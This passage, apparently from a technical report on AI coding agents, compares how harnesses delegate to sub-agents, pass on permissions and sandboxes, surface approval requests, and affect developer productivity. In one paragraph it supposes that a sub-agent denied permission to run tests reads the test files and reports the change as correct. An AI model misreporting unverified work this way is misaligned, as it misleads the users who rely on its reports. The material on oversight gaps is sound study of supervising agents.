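With *m* = 10%, two fully independent agents would together miss 1% of defects. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second agent would add nothing. Models trained on similar code are unlikely to be fully independent. The developer who trusted two agents because they agreed was assuming that they were.

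The paper also doesn't establish its claim about the goals of review. It lists team awareness as one of the four goals but leaves it out of the supporting argument, and later acknowledges that teams may lose informal conversations in which people learn from each other. That matters to someone like the developer who read every line to answer colleagues' questions. Much of the evidence for agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix a known problem, a different skill from recognising an unknown problem in a change that already passes its tests.

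The argument about approval without real checking is much stronger. Monperrus would predict the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found and the unchecked changes in the *Vibe-GUIDE* study. Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that anyone has understood the changes. But this is also a reason to give people fewer, smaller changes to review, chosen by how much damage a mistake could do. An agent's review may be enough for a small fix that the team can easily reverse. A change that deletes customer records needs a reviewer who understands it before it runs, because reverting the code will not restore the records.

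## Sub-agents and several sessions at once

A sub-agent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of its work. The user usually sees only the main agent's report of that work, so a sub-agent's mistakes are harder to notice than the main agent's. Users who open several sessions themselves can see each one, but they have to divide their attention and combine the results.

### Why a harness starts a second run

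The main reason to use a sub-agent is to keep the first conversation short. Before changing `kernS`, an agent may need to find every place in SymPy that calls it, and that search could bring in 24,000 tokens of file contents. If the run has 20 steps left, the harness sends those tokens another 20 times, or 480,000 tokens. If a sub-agent does the search and returns a 500-token summary, the same 20 steps resend only 10,000. The search uses tokens either way, and prompt caching makes the saving smaller.

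Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists other uses, such as giving a helper fewer tools or a cheaper model. Sub-agents can also work in parallel.

Little evidence suggests that delegation leads to better fixes. The search sub-agent that Xu and colleagues tested made little difference to the repairs. Barbaste and colleagues found some form of delegation in nine of their eleven systems, mostly for exploring code in parallel rather than writing it. They cite Anthropic's engineers, who warn that coding has fewer truly parallel tasks than research.

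### One delegation, step by step

In OpenCode, the search for callers of `kernS` would go like this:

1. The main model calls the `task` tool. It writes a prompt, such as "find every caller of `kernS` and list what each one passes to it", and picks a type of sub-agent, here the read-only `explore`.
2. The harness creates a child session linked to the first and runs the same loop in it.
3. The child searches and reads files, and none of this enters the parent's conversation.
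4. When the child finishes, the harness gives the parent only the text of its last message, as the result of the tool call.

A sub-agent has only the information the main model put in its prompt. If the user wrote "don't change how `kernS` handles strings" an hour ago, a sub-agent that edits code won't receive that rule unless the main model repeats it. In Claude Code, the built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents also start without the project's CLAUDE.md file, which keeps them fast and cheap.

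Codex CLI can instead copy the parent's whole conversation, or its last few turns, into the child. The copy keeps the user's messages and the agent's final answers but drops tool calls and reasoning. Copying the whole conversation would include the rule about strings, but copying only the last few turns might not.

Hermes blocks its sub-agents from contacting the user, so a sub-agent with an unclear task has to guess what the prompt meant or report the problem when it finishes.

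### From no helpers to trees of them

The table shows the July 2026 versions that Barbaste and colleagues studied. The limit for Codex CLI comes from OpenAI's *Subagents*.

| System | What the child starts with | How many run at once | What the child may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, mini-swe-agent | no sub-agents | none | nothing |
| Mistral Vibe | a new conversation | one, while the parent waits | read and search |
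| OpenHands | a new conversation with its own event log | several | whatever its definition file allows |
| OpenCode | a new session | several | whatever its own rules and the parent's `deny` rules allow |
| Codex CLI | all, part or none of the parent's conversation | up to 6 open threads by default | work within the parent's sandbox and approval settings |
| Hermes | a new conversation | 3 by default | use the parent's tools, except six blocked ones |
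| Pi, with an extension | a separate process | up to 4 | use the tools in its definition file |

Mistral Vibe is the easiest to supervise because only one agent is active at a time and the sub-agent cannot change anything, but it also saves the least time.

Codex builds a tree of threads, although by default a child thread cannot start its own children. If the user raises the depth limit to three levels and every agent above the last level starts three sub-agents, the tree has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. The cap on open threads limits how many sub-agents exist at once but not their total cost. OpenCode also turns nesting off by default, but has no depth limit once the user allows it. Pi's extension has no depth limit at all.

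Users can also control when delegation happens. According to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), Codex used to start sub-agents only when the user asked for them in the prompt, and version 0.142 in June made this one of several modes. In this on-request mode, a line in AGENTS.md cannot trigger delegation. In the new proactive mode, Codex may delegate whenever it judges that this would help. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's highest reasoning setting, `ultra`, also turns on automatic delegation, so a user who only wanted more careful reasoning may get several agents.

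### Which permissions pass to the child

A sub-agent should not be able to do anything the user has forbidden its parent to do. Hermes enforces this for tools by giving the sub-agent only tools its parent also has. OpenCode passes down the parent's `deny` rules and its rules about folders outside the project, but not its other rules. So if the user has set `ask` for shell commands only on the main agent, the sub-agent's own rules determine whether its commands need approval. Setting such a rule for every agent is safer.

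Codex sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox and any approval settings the user has changed during the session. This is convenient, but it can also remove restrictions the user meant to keep. A user can define a read-only reviewer, but OpenAI explains that the session's live settings, including `--yolo`, apply even if the sub-agent's file has different defaults. The reviewer may therefore not stay read-only if the user has turned off restrictions for the main agent.

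Claude Code's built-in sub-agents also inherit the parent's permission rules. Anthropic's documentation said that sub-agents in its "dynamic workflows" were an exception and would run in a mode that approves only limited file edits, whatever mode the session was in. In 2026, the security company PromptArmor found that they inherited the session's mode instead (*Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*). Inheritance is a reasonable design, and Codex does much the same, but Claude Code's harness is closed, so users could not find the discrepancy by reading its source code.

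### When nobody can answer

In an interactive Codex session, a sub-agent's approval request can appear while the user is looking at the main thread. The request is labeled with its thread's name, and the user can press `o` to open that thread before answering. This helps because the user may not have been following that work. More agents also produce more requests. At the rate Amazon measured for Kiro, four runs of 200 tool calls each would produce about 126 requests.

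If nobody can answer an approval request from a sub-agent, Codex makes the action fail and returns the error to the parent agent. OpenCode rejects all approval requests in runs without an interface. In the March 2026 snapshot of Claude Code, background sub-agents could not show approval requests, and a Mintlify guide from April explains that the harness refused the action rather than leaving the agent waiting forever. Anthropic documents a similar rule for scripted runs from version 2.1.302. In the default manual mode, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or program to approve it.

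Refusing dangerous actions by default is right, but it can weaken the result without the user noticing. If a sub-agent cannot get permission to run SymPy's tests, it might read the test files instead and report that the change looks correct. Before an unattended run, the user can add narrow allow rules for the commands it will certainly need, and ask for a list of refused actions in the final report.

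### What the parent's summary leaves out

When a sub-agent finishes, the parent's model reads the sub-agent's summary and then writes another for the user. In the search for callers of `kernS`, the sub-agent might look in only one folder and report "three callers". Nothing in that summary would show that the search was incomplete, and the user would see a diff that looks sensible but breaks a fourth caller. In Claude Code, the transcript shows the delegation as one row with the sub-agent's name and a short description of the task.

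A full record of a sub-agent's work often exists, but the user has to open it. Codex users can switch between threads with `/agent` and ask Codex to redirect or stop a sub-agent. OpenCode keeps each sub-agent as a session that the parent agent can resume, and OpenHands gives each one its own event log. Pi's example extension starts sub-agents with session saving turned off, so the user may want to watch their progress or change that setting.

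Codex has an experimental tool with a stricter format for repetitive jobs. It starts one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet, where each row might name a file to review. Every sub-agent has to report exactly once, and the user can require fixed fields such as `risk` and `follow_up`. If a sub-agent stops without reporting, Codex marks its row as an error. This makes missing work easy to see, though a completed row can still contain wrong information.

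### Separate working copies

Parallel agents that share a folder can overwrite each other's edits. Git offers a way around this called a worktree, which is a second folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch. The command

```
git worktree add ../sympy-docs -b docs
```

creates one for an agent that updates the documentation while another repairs `kernS` in the original folder. Mistral Vibe has an option to start a session in a worktree, and Claude Code can give a sub-agent one.

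A worktree separates only the files that git tracks. The agents may still share a database, and the new folder lacks any files that git ignores, so it may need setup. A worktree also doesn't stop a command from changing other folders. Claude Code checks for this and refuses Bash commands if it cannot verify that any git operation will stay inside the worktree. For PowerShell commands on Windows, it does a simpler check of the folder they run in.

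The user, or another agent, then has to merge the branches. Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines, but it does not detect changes that are logically incompatible. One agent might make `kernS` raise an error for malformed input while another writes a function that expects the input back unchanged. Both branches pass their own tests and merge without a reported conflict, but the combined program fails. With *n* branches, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could be incompatible in this way, or 3 pairs for three branches and 15 for six. Running the full tests after each merge at least shows which branch introduced a failure.

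*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several coding sessions at once. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

### Omnigent

Someone who uses agents from several vendors has several sets of permission rules. Omnigent, which Databricks released as an open-source alpha in June 2026, runs other companies' harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, under common policies. It has no editing loop of its own. Barbaste and colleagues call it a meta-harness.

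Omnigent's policies can depend on what has already happened in a session. In *Introducing Omnigent*, Zaharia and Uhlenhuth give the example of an agent that downloads a new package and later tries to run `git push`. Omnigent can require approval for the push because of the download, whereas an ordinary rule treats every push alike. It can also pause an agent after every $100 of spending, and it supports budgets across all of a user's sessions. To protect passwords and access tokens, it can give the agent a placeholder and insert the real value only when an approved request leaves the sandbox.

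Omnigent applies these policies through whatever means each harness provides, such as Claude Code's hooks, which run a program before or after a tool call. The protection therefore varies by harness, even though the interface is the same. For example, Omnigent puts Claude Code in its own sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in one. In July, only four of Omnigent's 23 adapters, the components that connect it to other harnesses, had live tests of their declared features.

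Omnigent's main example, Polly, is an agent that writes no code. It hands tasks to agents from six vendors, each task in its own worktree, and has an agent from a different vendor review the result. This could make the author and reviewer less likely to make the same mistake. But the vendor rule is only in Polly's prompt, and no code enforces it. Omnigent does enforce limits on how many agents Polly can start and how much damage they can do. There is no independent evidence yet on whether Omnigent helps users supervise agents better.

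### What people miss when they run several agents

There is little research on parallel use, and most of what follows comes from the study by Long and colleagues. Their 14 interviewees estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions open, and eight usually ran three. They mostly started a second session to fill time while the first was working. They typically followed one task closely and checked the others now and then. Ten kept every session visible at once, and the other four switched between full screens.

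Interviewees most often missed their agents' questions and errors. They would return to a session and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer. Some also forgot what they had told each agent, and seven kept written notes to help them remember. This fits the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

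A user running several agents cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents writing without a break would produce text about 19 to 26 times as fast as one person can read it.

A rough calculation shows how many sessions one person can keep busy. If an agent works for *W* minutes before it needs the user, who then takes *R* minutes to recall the task and respond, the number is about

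1 + *W* / *R*.

If each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the user's attention, one user can run three sessions. If the user needs another 5 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the number falls to two. The real number is lower in both cases because agents sometimes need the user at the same time.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps summaries of each session and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers worked on one set of six tasks with the tool and another set without it. They had 20 minutes for each set.

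| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, but the differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. With only 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in control. The speed measurement leaves out reviewing and merging code, which participants did not have to do and which parallel work makes harder. Participants also watched a short lesson on managing parallel agents before using the tool, which may have helped them as much as the dashboard did.

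The dashboard draws attention to agents that have stopped, failed or asked a question. The main reason developers step in is that an agent is doing the wrong thing, but the dashboard shows no sign of this while the agent keeps working. Nine of the 16 participants found the agents' work no easier to check with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked the agents fewer follow-up questions. Others said that switching between sessions by hand had at least forced them to work out what each agent was doing.

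## Terminal, editor, browser and pull request: the open systems compared

ParallelPilot's dashboard helped developers notice when an agent needed them, without changing the agents themselves. The choice of front end can similarly affect when users see an edit and how they can respond. They may see it before the harness writes it, just after, or the next morning in a pull request.

### Four kinds of front end

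A terminal shows the agent's run as text in the order it happens, and the user responds by typing. Terminal programs present approval requests differently. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a comparison based on source code, Aider prints its question in the running text, can group related questions, and defaults to "yes". Codex CLI opens a box on top of the conversation and queues further requests behind it. The box is harder to miss, but Aider's question leaves the preceding text in view.

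A terminal may not show every step. According to its *Changelog*, OpenCode has collapsed each run of tool calls and thoughts into a single row since version 2.3.0. This makes the final answer easier to find, but a user who wants to follow the `kernS` repair has to open the row or change the verbosity setting.

An editor front end puts the agent next to the user's open files. Cline does this as an extension, while the code editor Zed has a built-in panel for agents. The main advantage is that changes are easier to review. Zed can show all the agent's edits in one tab, where the user accepts or rejects each hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines). In the earlier example, an agent fixed `kernS` at step 4 and broke another function at step 8. A Zed user could reject the second change and keep the first, whereas OpenCode's undo would have removed both because they came from one message.

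OpenHands now has a browser front end called Agent Canvas. A desktop version is in preview, and OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.16.0* (2026) added Linux installers for it in August. Agent Canvas groups the agent's steps under short summaries such as "Ran a command". Panels beside the chat show the project's files, commits and uncommitted changes. To try a different instruction, the user can branch from an earlier message into a new conversation, which leaves the original intact.

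Some OpenHands controls do less than a user might expect. According to OpenHands, the budget meter compares spending with a cap but does not stop the agent when spending reaches it. The commit, push and pull request controls prompt the agent instead of running git directly, so the outcome still depends on the model.

With a pull request, the user hands over a task and comes back to a proposed change. In OpenCode, writing `/opencode` or `/oc` in a comment on an issue or pull request starts the agent, according to Armadillo, an independent command reference. Codex's cloud version runs in containers managed by OpenAI. A setup phase with network access installs the packages the user specified. OpenAI then removes any passwords or keys meant for setup before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

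The reviewer sees the diff and any test results, and can ask for changes or reject the pull request. Since nobody may be watching the run, protection has to come from the container beforehand and the review afterwards. A misunderstanding that a terminal user might have caught at the second step can reach the reviewer as a finished change.

### OpenCode's client and server

One harness can serve all four kinds of front end if it runs as a separate program. Typing `opencode` starts a server, which runs the agent, and a client, which displays the session in the terminal and sends the user's messages to the server. OpenCode publishes a machine-readable description of the server's interface so other developers can write clients for it.

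| Command | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| `opencode` | a terminal client and a server |
| `opencode web` | a browser client and a server |
| `opencode acp` | a connection to a code editor |
| `opencode attach` | a terminal client for a server that is already running |
| `opencode run` | a single task with no interactive client |

Because the server and client are separate, they can run on different machines. *OpenCode2 Beta*, by the hosting company Railway, describes a Railway service that keeps the files and tools on a remote computer while the user reviews work and answers approval requests on a laptop. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the laptop's files are safe. Mintlify notes that several terminals can also open the same session, so a user could start a run at one desk and check it from another.

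By default, the server accepts connections only from the user's own machine, and setting a password is optional. If the user opens the server to a network without a password, other people on that network could give the agent tasks.

How a permission rule works can depend on the client too. An `ask` rule makes the server wait for the client to answer, so a client with no user present needs its own policy for such requests. A `deny` rule doesn't need an answer, so it works the same way in every client.

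Agent Canvas has a similar design and can connect to OpenHands servers on the user's machine, in a container or in the cloud. Switching servers changes which computer the agent acts on and what happens when the user closes the terminal. A local installation stops, but a container or cloud server keeps running. The Stop button interrupts the agent but leaves its sandbox running.

Open licences make it easier for others to build front ends. The OpenHands developer kit that Wang and colleagues describe has an MIT licence, and Codex CLI has an Apache licence. Both licences let a company put its own interface on the harness without asking permission.

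### The Agent Client Protocol

A client written for OpenCode's server works only with OpenCode. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), created by Zed's developers, is an open standard for connecting any editor to any agent. Tessl's *Zed debuts Agent Client Protocol to connect AI coding agents* (2025) explains that before ACP, each editor needed a separate integration for each agent. Four editors and six agents would require 24 integrations, but with a shared protocol, each of the ten programs only has to implement that protocol once.

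The agents listed as compatible with Zed's *Agent Client Protocol* (ACP) include Cline, Codex CLI, goose, OpenCode, OpenHands and Pi. Neovim, Emacs and the JetBrains editors have also adopted it. Barbaste and colleagues found ACP in six of the eleven systems they studied. OpenHands also uses it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI behind its own interface.

With ACP, the `kernS` repair would go roughly as follows:

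1. The editor starts the agent in the background. The two programs agree on a version of the protocol and exchange lists of the optional features they support.
2. The editor opens a session in the SymPy folder and sends the user's request.
3. The agent sends updates with its messages, tool calls and diffs, and the editor displays them.
4. If the harness needs approval, it sends the editor a request with a set of options, and the editor returns the user's choice.

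The harness still determines which actions need approval. If it applies an edit without requiring approval, the editor can only show the edit. Moving OpenCode from a terminal to an editor therefore doesn't make it require approval for more actions.

Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol was designed around a sequence in which the user sends a message, the agent works, and the agent stops. In July 2026 the protocol's team published a draft of version 2, partly because agents had begun to work for longer and in the background (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). Version 2 is now in preview, so developers can build on it, but details may still change. The table compares the two versions, based on the protocol's migration guide.

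| What the user wants to do | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Send a correction during a run | many agents reject it | the agent must insert it or hold it for later |
| See whether the agent is busy | busy until it answers the user's message | running, idle, waiting for the user, or unknown |
| See that a file has gone | a deleted file can look like an empty one | deleting, moving and copying are separate operations |
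| Understand an approval request | its text often replaces the tool call's title | it has its own title, and can include the command and its folder |
| Stop one background job | no standard way | possible if the agent offers it |

Even version 2 of the protocol allows an agent either to insert a correction immediately or to hold it, a difference similar to that between Pi's two message queues. Users therefore still need to know how their harness handles messages.

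Stopping an agent has also become more complicated. In version 2, the ordinary cancel command stops the agent's main work but leaves any listed background jobs running. Closing the session stops those too. This matters more as harnesses move work to the background. OpenCode has run sub-agents there by default since version 2.3.0, and since 2.3.1 a command that exceeds its time limit continues in the background instead of ending. If an editor shows "idle" without listing background jobs, users could think everything has stopped.

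### What a partial connection leaves out

Even when two programs both support ACP, the user may lose features that were available in the terminal. In version 1 of OpenCode, for example, `/undo` and `/redo` do not work over ACP. The tutorial site Learn OpenCode recommends the editor's own undo instead, but this restores only the file, so the conversation no longer matches it, as also happens after an undo in Docker's agent.

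Approval modes can be harder to reach as well. The agent from the AI company Poolside has four, including one for planning, but only some editors show a menu for them. In the others, the user has to know to type `/mode` and the name of the mode. Someone who doesn't know this may stay in the default mode without realising there are others.

Version 1 lets an agent read files through the editor, which can include unsaved changes. Few editors implemented this consistently, and version 2 removes it. An agent that reads from disk may then plan a fix for an outdated copy of `kernS`. Editors can offer unsaved text through an MCP server instead, but it is simpler for the user to save everything before starting.

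Questions and sub-agents also depend on editor support. An editor that cannot display forms returns an error when the agent tries to use one to ask a question. In version 1, an editor must also opt in to receive updates from sub-agents. Otherwise it shows only the main agent, which makes delegated work even harder to check.

Sometimes a separate adapter program connects the editor to the harness. Zed, for instance, wrote the adapter that first connected its editor to Codex. A new harness feature may not reach the user until someone updates the adapter. Before relying on an editor for a long job, it is worth testing its important controls on a harmless task by sending a message during a slow command, refusing an action and undoing an edit.

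### Default settings

The next table compares five open systems with their default settings. The entries for Codex CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands follow their current documentation, except for OpenCode's sandbox entry. That entry and those for Aider and Pi come mainly from the July 2026 source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues.

| System | What runs without asking | Sandbox | Way back after a bad edit |
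|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | edits to files the user has supplied, commits, linting | none | `/undo` reverses the latest commit |
| Codex CLI, in a folder under version control | reads, edits and commands within the project | operating system, network off | frequent commits, which OpenAI recommends |
| OpenCode 2 | everything except reading `.env` files | none in July 2026 | `/undo` takes back a whole response |
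| OpenHands Agent Canvas | depends on the confirmation policy | none with the npm installation, a container with Docker | a new conversation branched from an earlier message |
| Pi | everything | none built in | an earlier point in the conversation, with files unchanged |

OpenCode's defaults have become more permissive in most respects. Version 1 asked before the agent left the project folder and blocked it from reading `.env` files. An early beta of version 2 still asked about other folders. According to the current documentation, the agent can read and edit files outside the project without asking, and asks only about `.env` files. Users who upgrade and want the old prompt for outside folders have to add a rule.

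Plan mode in OpenCode 2 is also weaker than its name suggests. The plan agent's editing tools can change only files in a folder for plans, but the agent starts from the same base rules as other agents, and those allow every shell command. Its rules would therefore let it change a project file with a command, although its instructions may discourage this. With an added `ask` rule for shell commands, the plan agent would need the user's approval to run them. Codex users can get an enforced limit by switching to read-only mode with `/permissions`.

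For a first run, OpenHands' *Install Agent Canvas* suggests a quick command that gives the agent the same access as the user's account. It recommends Docker, which is safer, to people who specifically want a sandbox. But its example Docker command shares a whole `projects` folder with the container, so an agent working on SymPy could also change the user's other projects there. Sharing only the SymPy folder avoids this.

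### Counting the requests in one repair

Suppose an agent repairing `kernS` reads six files, makes two edits, runs the tests three times and downloads one missing package. Each of the twelve actions is a separate tool call, none of the files is a `.env` file, and the tests don't need the network. The counts below are derived from the documented rules, not from test runs.

| System and setting | Approval requests | What the user sees at each |
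|---|---|---|
| OpenCode 2, default | 0 | no requests |
| Pi, default | 0 | no requests |
| Codex CLI, folder under version control | 1 | the installation, because it needs the network |
| Codex CLI, folder without version control | 6 | both edits, three test commands and the installation |
| OpenHands in an editor, default | 12 | every read, edit and command |

Codex recommends read-only access when a folder has no version control, because the user could not easily recover the old files. That explains the difference between one request and six. Codex can also start in read-only mode in an ordinary repository until the user marks the folder as trusted.

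The last row describes the older OpenHands command-line program, which connects to editors through ACP. OpenHands no longer maintains it. For other OpenHands front ends, the number of requests depends on the confirmation policy the developer has set. The developer kit's documentation gives `ConfirmRisky` as the default. Under that policy, there would be one request if the installation were the only action rated HIGH or UNKNOWN.

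Aider doesn't fit the table because its model has no tools. The user supplies the six files, which takes time but triggers no approval requests. Aider then writes and commits the edits. It can run the tests, but the user has to help install the package. A low count of approval requests can therefore mean that the harness lets the agent do more without approval, or that the user does more of the work.

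The number of requests is also a poor guide to whether the user would catch a mistake. Suppose the second edit wrongly changes how `kernS` handles strings. In Codex's normal setup, the only request is for a download, and if the installation comes last, both edits are already on disk. The OpenHands user can refuse the bad edit, but if the agent reads all the files first, that edit is the eighth request, after six harmless reads and one good edit. People often approve requests without reading them, so the user could easily let it through.

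With OpenCode's default settings, the user may see even less. There are no approval requests, and the terminal collapses consecutive tool calls, so all twelve actions could appear as one row above a message that the bug is gone. This is convenient if the user reads the diff afterwards, but it leaves little chance to notice a mistake during the run.

Small changes to the settings can greatly change the number of approval requests. OpenCode's documentation suggests a common setup that asks before most shell commands, which would produce four requests here, for the three test runs and the installation. If the user answered "allow always" to the first test run and the saved pattern covered the other two, the total would fall to two. In Codex, the `untrusted` approval setting also produces four. Setting approvals to `never` while keeping the sandbox eliminates the requests, but the download then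 fails because the network is off and Codex cannot ask for access.

### Choosing a front end

The controlled studies described earlier don't show whether people supervise an agent better in a terminal or an editor. *Vibe-GUIDE*, AgentStepper and ParallelPilot each tested an added view or tool, but none compared the same agent in two kinds of front end. Usage figures wouldn't settle the question either, since people may choose an editor because they already work in one. A better starting point is what the user needs to see and control.

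A terminal suits people who already work with commands or connect to a remote machine. Among the terminal agents, Aider suits people who want to choose the files and work in short rounds. Codex CLI suits people who want few interruptions but still want the operating system to limit what the agent can do. Pi suits people who want to choose and add their own protections.

An editor suits users who expect to keep some of the agent's changes and reject others, because this is easiest with the surrounding code in view. A browser or desktop app is better suited to several conversations at once or to work on other machines. Its summaries help users keep track of the work, but they will still want to open the details before accepting an important change.

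A pull request fits work that the user can describe fully in advance and that a colleague will review anyway. The `kernS` bug qualifies because the issue gives the exact input and error. But if the task needs an unlisted package, an agent in an offline container cannot simply ask for it, so the environment needs as much preparation as the request.

Users can combine these options. With OpenCode, a user could plan a feature in the terminal, connect an editor for the parts that need judgement, and delegate a routine fix by commenting on an issue. The safest approach is to set firm limits with `deny` rules on the server and check how each front end handles everything else.

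## The effect on speed, cost and the developer's workload

A coding agent can finish a repair in minutes, but its user still has to spend time describing the task, answering requests and checking the result. Findings on the overall effect range from tasks taking 19% longer to developers making almost three times as many commits. Much of that range exists because the studies measured different things.

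### When an agent saves time

The time a developer saves on one task is

time saved = *H* − (*S* + *M* + *R* + *F*),

where *H* is the time to do the task by hand, *S* the time to specify it for the agent, *M* the time to supervise the run, *R* the time to review the result, and *F* the time to fix what is wrong. The last four roughly match the kinds of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found, with planning and limits under *S*. Only the developer's own minutes count. The agent's running time matters if the developer sits and waits for it.

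Suppose the `kernS` repair would take an hour by hand. The table shows three ways it might go with an agent, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Minutes | Smooth run | Five interruptions | Missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Specify | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Supervise | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Review | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fix | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| **Saved** | **30** | **−5** | **−90** |

In the second case, the developer is working on something else, and each question from the agent takes seven minutes to read, answer and recover from. The agent still saves two minutes after four questions, but a fifth makes using it slower than working by hand.

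In the third case, the fix changes how `kernS` handles strings. Nobody notices for a week, and tracing the fault then takes two hours. If this happened in more than a quarter of runs, it would cancel the average gain. Careful review can therefore save more time than it takes. Ten more minutes of checking that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would save 18 minutes of tracing on average.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes a senior Microsoft developer whose coding tasks often needed 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and several more about errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so the clarifications alone would take 50 to 150 minutes. The developer still found the agent useful, because the waits left time for meetings and for reviewing other people's work.

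### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), the best-known experiment, found that AI made developers slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid sixteen developers $150 an hour to work on real tasks from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years and listed the tasks themselves. Each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

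Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

One likely reason is that people who know a project well can do a task quickly by hand, so an agent saves them less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier Google trial in which 96 engineers did the same assigned task. AI tools cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

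The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR considers the true gain likely to be larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour, probably put others off.

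A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to fill in the missing people and tasks and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its assumptions are deliberately generous, so this is closer to a test of how much selection could matter than to a best estimate.

The gap between what developers believed and what the first trial measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gains in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little to the project, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported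 the smallest gains in value.

### Pull requests at two companies

Company records cover far more people than a trial can. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for several years before the company offered them two terminal agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026. They used data from engineers who never used either agent to estimate how many pull requests the first group would have merged without them.

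Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than expected (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The same calculation with a false start date in October 2025 showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already diverging from the expected trend before adoption. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but that drop could be due to chance.

The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Part of this difference may arise because engineers use agents more in weeks when they have more coding to do.

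In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a second company asked engineers to merge twice as many pull requests per person within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

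AI probably accounts for only part of that. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. Two other methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

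The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That measure misses faults that developers fix without a reversal, and code that works but is hard to maintain.

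The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits the results of the first METR trial, which used large, mature projects.

### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked developers' work from lines of code to finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

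Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work while the developer supervises brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone and return a pull request brought it to 180%. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

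The large figures need some care because they average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. People may also adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, which would inflate its measured effect. The same method found a 23% rise after developers adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, though Docker may also make people more productive.

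Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, such as review. Their estimates imply that code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3),

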